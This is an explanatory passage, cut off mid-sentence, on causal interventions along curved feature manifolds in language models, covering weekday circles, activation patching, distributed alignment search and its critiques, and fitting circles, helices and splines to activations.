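# Causal Interventions Along Curved Feature Manifolds in Neural Networks

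## Activations, curved features and interventions

Language models hold some quantities, such as the day of the week or the size of a number, as positions on circles, helices and other curves in their internal activity. In a causal intervention along such a curve, researchers pause the model partway through a computation, move its internal state to another position on the curve, let the computation continue, and check whether the output changes to match the new position. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most tools in that field treat a concept as a straight direction rather than a curve.

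### From tokens to output scores

A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The running example is the prompt "Two days from Monday is", from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers from a learned table. Each layer then updates the list at every token position. The list at one layer and one position is an activation.

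Each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, which is how the position of "is" comes to hold anything about Monday. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. It multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number (the original transformer turned negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is:

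activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a LLaMA-type model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever an early layer or a researcher writes there remains available to all later layers.

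After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the next token comes from that distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full calculation. Only the logits at the last position decide the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. For the model to answer "Wednesday", information about Monday therefore has to move from the position of "Monday" to the position of "is" as the model runs through its layers. Editing the activation at "Monday" after this transfer is too late to affect the answer.

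### Directions, planes and the week

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in that space. The projection of an activation h onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. On a weak reading this is true of only some concepts, while on a strong reading it is true of every concept and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

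Directions suit concepts that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The days of the week differ by their position in a repeating cycle, which can be represented as a circle. If Monday is day 0 at angle 0 and each day advances the angle by 360/7 degrees (about 51.4), day k has the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7).

| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
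| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Without the sine column, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Projecting the circle onto a slightly tilted line separates the seven points but puts them out of weekly order. Laying the days out in order along a line places Sunday and Monday six steps apart.

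Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. Suppose the values of a concept stand in a continuous one-to-one correspondence with their representations. Then the representations must have the same topology as the concept: an interval becomes a curve with two ends, a circle becomes a closed loop. A closed loop cannot fit into a line without doubling back on itself, so a cyclic concept needs at least a plane. (The premise does real work here. Seven day names are only seven labels, and a model could give each one an unrelated direction, at the price of losing the fact that Sunday and Monday are neighbours.)

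The plane also makes the arithmetic simple, because "two days from" is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, so adding 102.9 gives 360, which is Monday. Engels and colleagues found such weekday circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each circle is a feature manifold, the curve or surface that a feature traces in activation space as its value varies. The angle is its intrinsic coordinate, which specifies a point's position on the manifold.

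A plane through the origin is one kind of linear subspace, a flat part of the space where adding or rescaling vectors always gives another vector in the same part. To find a promising subspace among 4,096 dimensions, researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA centres a set of activations on its mean and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Two or three of these components are enough for a plot, and a few dozen give a smaller space to work in.

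However, PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance may still matter a great deal to the model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the ranking also depends on how length is measured, since stretching one axis can change the order. Chris Olah warns in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that even when a manifold looks clean in its first few components, the remaining components may not be noise and may be needed to put the points at the right distances from one another.

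### Two senses of "nonlinear"

Whether a circle counts as a nonlinear representation depends on which of two claims one means, and researchers have often conflated them.

The circle of weekdays is nonlinear in one sense, because its points lie along a curve. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday falls inside the circle, where there is no day, and the days of the week can't be put in order along any single direction.

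The other claim is about how the feature combines with the rest of the activation. The circle lies inside a flat two-dimensional subspace. Multiplying the activation by a matrix recovers the two coordinates, and the weekday's contribution adds to those of other features just as a contribution along a single direction would. The circle is linear in this sense, although computing the angle from the two coordinates requires a nonlinear function, the arctangent. Engels and colleagues accept both descriptions of their circles, and they use the phrase "one-dimensionally linear" in their title to distinguish the two.

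Olah considers the second property more fundamental. In Anthropic's formulation, this property means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity acts as scaling. Making a feature stronger or weaker then moves a point away from or towards the origin, and a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Most interpretability methods would still work if features turned out to have several dimensions. If addition failed, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a model's weights.

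Modell and colleagues show that Mistral 7B's weekday loop, which looks round in the first two principal components, also bends through a third. The loop is still linear in Olah's sense because it lies in a flat three-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space.

The phrase "weak linear representation hypothesis" is similarly ambiguous. Barez and colleagues use it to mean that some concepts are directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses it for a more specific claim, that activations are sums of points from nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are straight rays from the origin. This second claim covers the weekday circle, which is an exception to the first.

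### Reading a value is not the same as using it

Suppose a researcher trains a linear map from the activations at the weekday's position to the plane of the circle, and it returns the right day for every prompt. Such a map is called a probe, and information that a probe can recover is called decodable. The model may not use that information to compute its answer. Once attention has copied the day to the last position, the original can remain fully decodable at the position of "Monday" even though nothing further depends on it. An activation can also drive the output while a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) documents both mismatches in an image model that counts objects, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports directions in a language model that are decodable but have only weak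 influence.

Yao and colleagues show that a probe's weights and a vector added to an activation transform differently under a change of coordinates, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. If an invertible matrix A maps the activations to new coordinates, an added vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The best direction for reading the day therefore need not be a good direction for changing it.

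Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe found and tests whether the network's behaviour suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this method with making the distinction between decodability and causality explicit. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. By that definition, even a clean circle is not a feature if only a probe can use it.

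### Changing an activation

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe the basic intervention as replacing the activation at a chosen layer and continuing the forward pass, the model's run from input to output. The change affects only later computation. Methods differ in how they obtain the new value.

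In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Two days from Friday is", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the destination prompt, "Two days from Monday is", but overwrites the activation at the weekday's position with the saved one. If that activation carries the day, the answer should change from "Wednesday" to "Sunday". The two prompts share their language, their format and the number two, so the patch mainly tests the effect of the day. A patch that produces an answer shows that the patched-in activation was sufficient for it, and a patch that destroys an answer shows that the overwritten activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies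 the other, since models often have backup components that take over when the main one fails.

Mean ablation instead overwrites all or part of an activation with its mean over many prompts, which removes the information that varied between them. On the weekday circle, the mean of the seven days is the centre, because both columns of coordinates in the table sum to zero. The centre is equally far from every day.

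A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations at a chosen strength. It is usually computed by subtracting one average activation from another. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a truthfulness vector, computed by averaging the activations from true statements and subtracting the average from similar false ones. This method works well for a feature that lies along a straight line but poorly for one that lies on a circle, such as the days of the week, because the vector that moves Monday to Friday does not move Tuesday to Saturday.

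With any of these methods, the edited activation may be on-manifold, meaning close to those the model produces on ordinary inputs, or off-manifold, meaning far from them. Training shapes how later layers respond to on-manifold activations but doesn't directly constrain their response to off-manifold ones. An odd output after an off-manifold edit may therefore come from a disrupted computation and reveal nothing about the feature. Even mean ablation carries this risk, because it can move an activation to the centre of the weekday circle, which is off-manifold.

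### Measuring the effect, and what it tests

Most studies measure an intervention's effect by a logit difference, such as the logit of "Sunday" minus the logit of "Wednesday". The softmax denominator cancels, so this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Raw probabilities are harder to compare. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that a logit difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that merely favours names of days. However, the difference can grow when the old answer's logit falls and the new answer's does not rise, which can happen if a patch simply damages the model. Studies also differ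 in which logit they subtract from which, so readers need to know the order to interpret the sign.

To test whether the model uses the curve, we can set the angle in the weekday plane to Friday's 205.7 degrees as it processes "Two days from Monday is". The model should output "Sunday" if its later layers compute the answer from that angle, and still output "Wednesday" if they don't use the plane. A third answer, or nonsense, may only mean that the edit moved the activation off the manifold. Trying all seven angles makes the test stricter, because each step of 51.4 degrees must move the answer by exactly one day.

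A model that treated the days as seven separate labels would also give seven correct answers, so those answers alone don't show that the feature is continuous. Olah suggests that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence that it is. Besides the right top answer, Wurgaft and colleagues want the whole output distribution after an intervention to resemble one that the model produces without intervention, with most of the probability on one day and much of the remainder on its neighbours.

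Work on curved features has five steps, each depending on the one before. Researchers first locate the layer, token position and subspace that carry the variable, then fit a circle or other curve to the activations there. Next, they move the activation to the point on the curve that represents a new value and run the rest of the model. They compare the curved path with a straight one between the same endpoints, because if the straight path gives equally natural outputs, there is no reason to prefer the curve. Finally, they judge whether the model computes with the curve, or whether a set of separate labels, a backup copy of the variable or damage from the intervention would explain the same outputs.

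## Locating a variable by swapping a subspace between prompts

Before researchers can fit a circle to the days of the week, they need to know which part of which activation represents the day. Activation patching can narrow the search to a layer and a token position, but it replaces the whole activation there, which also encodes other information, such as the number of days to add and the wording of the prompt. In an interchange intervention, researchers replace only the part they expect to encode one variable, then compare the result with a prediction they made in advance.

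### Testing a prediction with two prompts

The prediction comes from a causal model, a small program with named variables that the researcher writes as a guess at how the network solves the task. For the weekday prompts, three variables are enough: Day, Offset, and Answer = Day + Offset, modulo 7 so that Monday (0) follows Sunday (6). For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", Day is 0, Offset is 2, and Answer is 2, or Wednesday.

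The researcher then chooses a base prompt, which receives the change, and a source prompt, which supplies the new value. Let the base be "Two days from Monday is" and the source "Three days from Friday is". If the causal model takes Day from the source and keeps the base's Offset, it computes two days from Friday and answers Sunday. If it takes only Offset from the source, it answers Thursday. Taking both gives Monday, the source's answer, and taking neither gives Wednesday. All four answers differ, so the researcher can tell from the output which variable a swap has moved.

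The researcher then tries the same swap in the network. This works like activation patching, but the researcher replaces only the part of the base activation suspected of carrying Day, using the matching part of the source activation. If that part carries Day but not Offset, the network should output "Sunday". One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. Random guessing would score about 14% with seven possible days and 50% with two possible answers.

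### Swapping a subspace

The part to be swapped is usually a linear subspace. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as

h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

R has one column for each dimension of the subspace, and the columns are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its coordinates inside the subspace. The bracket is therefore the difference between source and base in those coordinates, and multiplying by R converts this difference back to a full-length vector. The new activation has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the base's everywhere else.

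Suppose an activation had only three numbers, the cosine and sine of the day's angle followed by the offset. The base is then (1.00, 0.00, 2) and the source (−0.90, −0.43, 3). Let the columns of R be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The coordinates are (1.00, 0.00) for the base and (−0.90, −0.43) for the source, a difference of (−1.90, −0.43). Adding this difference to the first two numbers of the base gives (−0.90, −0.43, 2), which is Friday with the offset still at 2.

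Swapping along the first column alone would give (−0.90, 0.00, 2), a point inside the circle, exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. Tilting the single direction helps only in special cases. A direction parallel to the line from Monday to Friday moves Monday exactly onto Friday, but it works for only two of the other 20 pairs of days (Tuesday with Thursday, Saturday with Sunday). For the rest, the result mixes one coordinate of the source day with one of the base day. The swap has to replace both coordinates, so a circle needs at least two dimensions.

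### How DAS learns the subspace

In a real network nobody knows R beforehand, and individual neurons can be a poor guide to it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

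and the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is always right. In the causal model, one variable stores the first input and another stores the second. Take the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1), and swap the variable for the first input. The causal model now has two 1s and predicts "true".

The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. The network has a separate variable for the first input, stored along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which mixes both neurons. The base has coordinate 0 along this direction, and the source has coordinate 1. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "true". Swapping only the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the variable appears to be missing.

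Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent. For each training pair, the causal model supplies the answer that should follow the swap. DAS performs the swap with the current R and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that answer. It then adjusts R to reduce the loss while keeping its columns orthonormal. The network's weights and the causal model stay frozen.

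R is specific to one layer, one token position and one number of dimensions, and researchers generally choose these by trying many combinations. Feucht and colleagues trained R after every attention and MLP step in Llama-3.1-8B, with one to eight dimensions for weekdays and months. They kept the number of dimensions with the best test score, which was usually the largest they tried. Other versions of DAS also learn the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which trains an adjustable boundary between the dimensions to swap and those to leave alone. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) trains masks that settle at 0 or 1 for each dimension.

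With this much fitting, testing on held-out pairs is essential. For a plane in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, R has 8,192 entries, more than enough to memorise a small set of prompts. The IIA values in the original DAS tables were computed on training pairs, so they measure how well an alignment can fit those pairs but not how well it generalises.

DAS doesn't succeed with every hypothesis at every location. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For a causal model that first computes whether each pair matches, DAS reached 100% IIA in the first layer, while no alignment with groups of individual neurons scored above 73%. In the third layer, DAS was close to the chance level of 50%. For a rival causal model that stores the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near chance in every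 layer.

However, DAS succeeds more easily in wider layers. On untrained networks with random weights, its IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide layer contains so many random mechanisms that the search can find one that produces the required outputs.

A subspace can also get a perfect score while encoding a different variable from the one in the causal model. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether the first word implies the second. A further search inside that subspace split it into representations of the two words themselves, with 97 to 98% IIA. The original subspace therefore encoded the two words,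 which are enough to work out the relation, but BERT had not yet computed the relation itself.

### What a swap leaves open about shape

Even if swapping a subspace changes the day on every held-out pair, the days inside it may form a circle, a line or an irregular scatter. Each swap copies coordinates that the network produced for a real day, so it doesn't test points between days or a rule such as "turn by 51.4 degrees". Seven points always fit in a flat six-dimensional space, so with six or more dimensions DAS can transfer seven unrelated labels as well as seven points on a circle.

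The columns of R also don't give the axes of a circle. Rotating them within the subspace changes every coordinate but leaves the swap unchanged, because the formula depends only on RRᵀ. For example, Feucht and colleagues successfully swap the answer at a layer where probes at the same token position don't yet find a circle.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They argue that a swap can produce the predicted output through a subspace the model doesn't normally use.

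Their construction combines two directions. Activations differ between the source and the base along the disconnected direction, but the difference doesn't affect anything later in the network. Activations on ordinary prompts barely vary along the dormant direction, but a change there would alter the output. Swapping along either direction alone therefore has little or no effect. Swapping along the diagonal between them alters the output because it shifts the activation along the dormant direction by half the difference along the disconnected one.

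They demonstrate this in a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction with no component along the third number, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so it doesn't distinguish the two swaps.

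To find the effect in a language model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one name as the giver of something. For example, the model completes "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that several attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

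Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the position signal, once in the hidden activation of that MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, and reported how far it fell as a percentage of its original value. A fall of 0% means no effect, and a fall of more than 100% means the model now favours the repeated name on average.

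| Swapped part | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

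The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, the matrix's nullspace, have no effect on anything later. Removing the nullspace part of a genuine direction should barely change its effect, but in the MLP it removes most of the effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the main name-copying heads cannot read, and there the effect remains after either change.

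Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Subspaces of 100 dimensions showed the same pattern, so a plane fitted to the weekdays could have the same problem. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

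These numbers could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals about name position that cancel out, and that the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely, because it would require near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer, and because random weights produce the same effect.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and use the copying network to argue that the test based on the nullspace would also reject good explanations. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction (0, 0, 1) as faithful. The network's output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that shorter vector moves the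 output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so (0, 0, 1) fails the test.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the line that the vector spans, which means stretching it back to length 1. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues expect the stretching to make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes the test, because its remaining part also points along (0, 2, 1). The copying network has only one direction that matters to the output, so it is too simple to show whether the test can tell good directions from bad ones.

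Their more general point doesn't rely on this calculation. Earlier layers spread a variable over many directions, and there is no reason to expect the next matrix to respond to all of them. Some overlap with the nullspace is therefore normal even for a variable the model uses. A large overlap is a reason for further checks but isn't conclusive on its own.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time, as a failure to find any structure. A percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. That example doesn't fit this experiment well, because the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a fall of 46.7% would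 cut the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three components of that strength would reverse the answer.

The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do nothing more than make the model give the source prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues ask for many training pairs and separate test pairs.

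Despite the disagreement between the two groups, Wu and colleagues got almost the same figures as the original when they repeated the name experiment, with 70% IIA in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update at a token position has to pass through it, and then checking which components write to the subspace and which read from it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) offers another safeguard, a method that chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible with one another. Because the method doesn't optimise the effect of a swap, its objective doesn't reward combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

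### Comparing the learned part with the whole activation

The problem also occurs in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained one-dimensional DAS across 78 tasks in six small language models and compared each result with a swap of the whole activation at the same location. Swapping along the learned direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful produces a larger fall than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%.

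Swapping part of an activation can change the output more than swapping all of it. For small changes, the effects of swapping parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which the activation has two numbers, the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output changes by the sum of the changes to the two numbers. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also increases the second number, which is the same for both prompts. Swapping along the direction at right angles lowers the output by 0.207. In the dormant pathway case, where the output depends on the second number alone, swapping the whole activation would do nothing, but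 swapping along the best single direction would still raise the output by 0.5.

Cross-entropy encourages this excess because it keeps rewarding DAS for making the predicted answer more probable, even beyond the level that the source prompt produces. In the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. DAS with cross-entropy typically moved the output 1.64 to 3.00 times as far as that, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the same starting directions to match the effect of changing the prompt. The typical result came within 3% of that effect, so the training objective caused most of the excess.

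IIA can miss this because it counts only whether the answer is right. The learned part and the whole activation can both score 100% even if their effects on the logits are far apart. The restriction to linear subspaces also matters, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether causal abstraction is enough once the alignment map may be nonlinear. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess with a single straight direction, so restricting the subspace to be linear doesn't rule one out.

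They propose reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside the effect of swapping each learned direction. A variable may depend on two parts of the sentence at once, so they also measure what the location adds when they swap it together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger of the two figures. If the learned direction has a larger effect than this, the difference doesn't count as evidence about the location. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole activation did not, even by the larger figure. Most of these learned effects were small, and a high score at one of these locations would not be evidence that the model uses it.

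They also recommend repeating the swap with all later attention patterns frozen at their values from the base prompt. Across all locations, freezing removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the effect of whole-activation swaps. Much of the excess therefore arises because the learned direction makes later positions attend more to the edited one.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies another limitation of swapping at one location at a time. In a family of cubic models, single-site patching can't detect 30.0% of the family's dimensions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

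Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only single directions inside the network, but a weekday circle needs a plane. In the last activation, the excess persisted in subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions, so a plane swap should also be compared with a whole-activation swap. This comparison needs different prompts from those that test whether Day and Offset are separate. A whole-activation swap from "Three days from Friday is" can transfer the offset as well as the day and produce "Monday", which would make a correct weekday plane look wrong. With "Two days from Friday is" as the source, both swaps should lead to "Sunday", and their effects on the logits can be compared directly.

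## Fitting a circle, helix or curve to activations

A swap can transfer only a value that some source prompt contains. Researchers need a formula for the curve if they want to write "Friday" without running a Friday prompt, or to write a point between Monday and Tuesday. Fitting the curve means finding one map from an activation to its intrinsic coordinate and another from a coordinate back to an activation. Fitting methods differ in which of the two maps they optimise.

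### The circular probe

Engels and colleagues fitted their weekday circles on 49 prompts, which pair each of the seven days with offsets of one to seven days. From each prompt they took the activation x at the day's token. PCA supplies a matrix W whose five rows are the directions of greatest variation, so Wx is a list of five numbers. Linear regression then finds the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises

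Σ ‖PWx − [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]‖²

where α is the day's number, from 0 to 6. For months, 12 replaces 7. The labels have to supply the order of the days and the length of the cycle, and the formula assumes equal steps.

Reducing the activations to five components guards against overfitting, because a regression on all 4,096 dimensions could fit 49 activations to almost any ordering of the days.

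To read the day from a new activation, we compute PWx and take the angle. A result of (−0.50, 0.60) has an angle of 129.8 degrees, which is 2.5 steps from Monday, or halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. Writing a day goes the other way:

new activation = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(target − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the mean activation over the prompts and the target is the chosen point on the circle. P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns two coordinates into the shortest list of five numbers that P maps to them, and Wᵀ expands this list to full length. Applying the probe to the new activation returns the target exactly. (The published formula subtracts x̄ itself from the target, but the dimensions match only if PWx̄ takes its place.)

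The shortest list of component values may not be typical of real activations. Suppose Friday activations are above average in two of the five components, but the probe gives weight to only one of them. The pseudoinverse raises only that component, so the result differs from a real Friday activation.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the numbers from 0 to 99 with a generalized helix, which combines one linear component with circles of several periods. For k periods, the number a has 2k + 1 coordinates:

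B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

They chose the periods by applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, to the activations of the language model GPT-J for 360 numbers. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The number 37 then has the linear coordinate 37 and these positions on the four circles:

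| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 |

For the number 37, the angle at period 10 gives the last digit, 7. The linear coordinate and the angle at period 100 distinguish 37 from 27 and 47.

To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations at the number's token to 100 principal components and regressed them on the nine functions in B(a). Reversing the PCA maps the resulting coefficients back to the full activation space, giving a matrix C with one column per function. The only label needed is the number itself. The regression predicts the activation from the value, the reverse of the circular probe, so writing the value 37 only requires multiplying C by B(37). Reading uses the pseudoinverse of C, which returns the nine coordinates of an activation.

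The fit depends on the range of numbers. GPT-J's first principal component rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, so a single helix covering both two- and three-digit numbers would fit badly. The Fourier transform is also sensitive to the range, showing period 2 with 360 numbers but not with 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a limitation and justify period 2 by its effect in later interventions.

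Adding basis functions lowers the fitting error, and 100 independent functions would fit the activations for 100 numbers exactly, however those activations are arranged. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tried every combination of one to four periods and compared each helix with a polynomial that had the same number of terms.

Two of the nine functions, the linear term and the sine at period 100, have a correlation of −0.78 between 0 and 99, so the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little change in the error. The sine at period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the data can't determine its column of C. At 37.5 this sine is −1 and the matching cosine is 0, so the formula's prediction for the period-2 circle is unreliable there.

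### Splines through averages

A spline is a chain of polynomials, usually cubic, whose positions, slopes and second derivatives match where they meet. It doesn't require the points to lie on a circle or be equally spaced. Wurgaft and colleagues took activations at the last token in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them by correct answer, which gives seven averages for weekdays. Each average's coordinate is its angle in the first two components, so the days can be unequally spaced. A periodic spline passes through all seven averages and closes the loop. For letters and ages, which form open curves, the coordinate is the position in the sequence, and the spline's second derivative is zero at both ends.

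Evaluating the spline at any coordinate gives a point in the 64-component PCA space. Reversing the PCA maps this point back to the full activation space, and the part of the prompt's activation outside the 64 components stays unchanged. Finding the coordinate of a given activation is harder, because only the averages have known coordinates. For any other activation, a researcher has to search for the nearest point on the curve.

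The spline passes through every average by construction, so its perfect fit at those points is not evidence that the activations follow the curve. Between two days, its path depends on assuming that the curve is smooth. The PCA step doesn't restrict the weekday fit, because 49 activations vary along at most 48 directions. With noisier data, a smoothing spline can pass near the averages instead of through them. Wurgaft and colleagues used one for a video model of a car on a hill, after sorting the model's activations into 100 bins by the car's position.

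A surface needs two coordinates and can be fitted with a thin-plate spline, which passes through the given points while bending as little as possible, as measured by the integral of its squared second derivatives. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted such splines to the activations for words that a prompt had arranged on a 5-by-5 grid or a 9-by-9 cylinder. To make the cylinder close, they added copies of each point one period before and after its real position.

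Averaging works when many prompts share a value. It is less suitable for something like a release date, which can take thousands of values. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the Manifold Probe, which learns the shape of the curve from such data. For activations x with concept values z, it looks for a function f and a linear probe (w, b) that agree with each other, minimising

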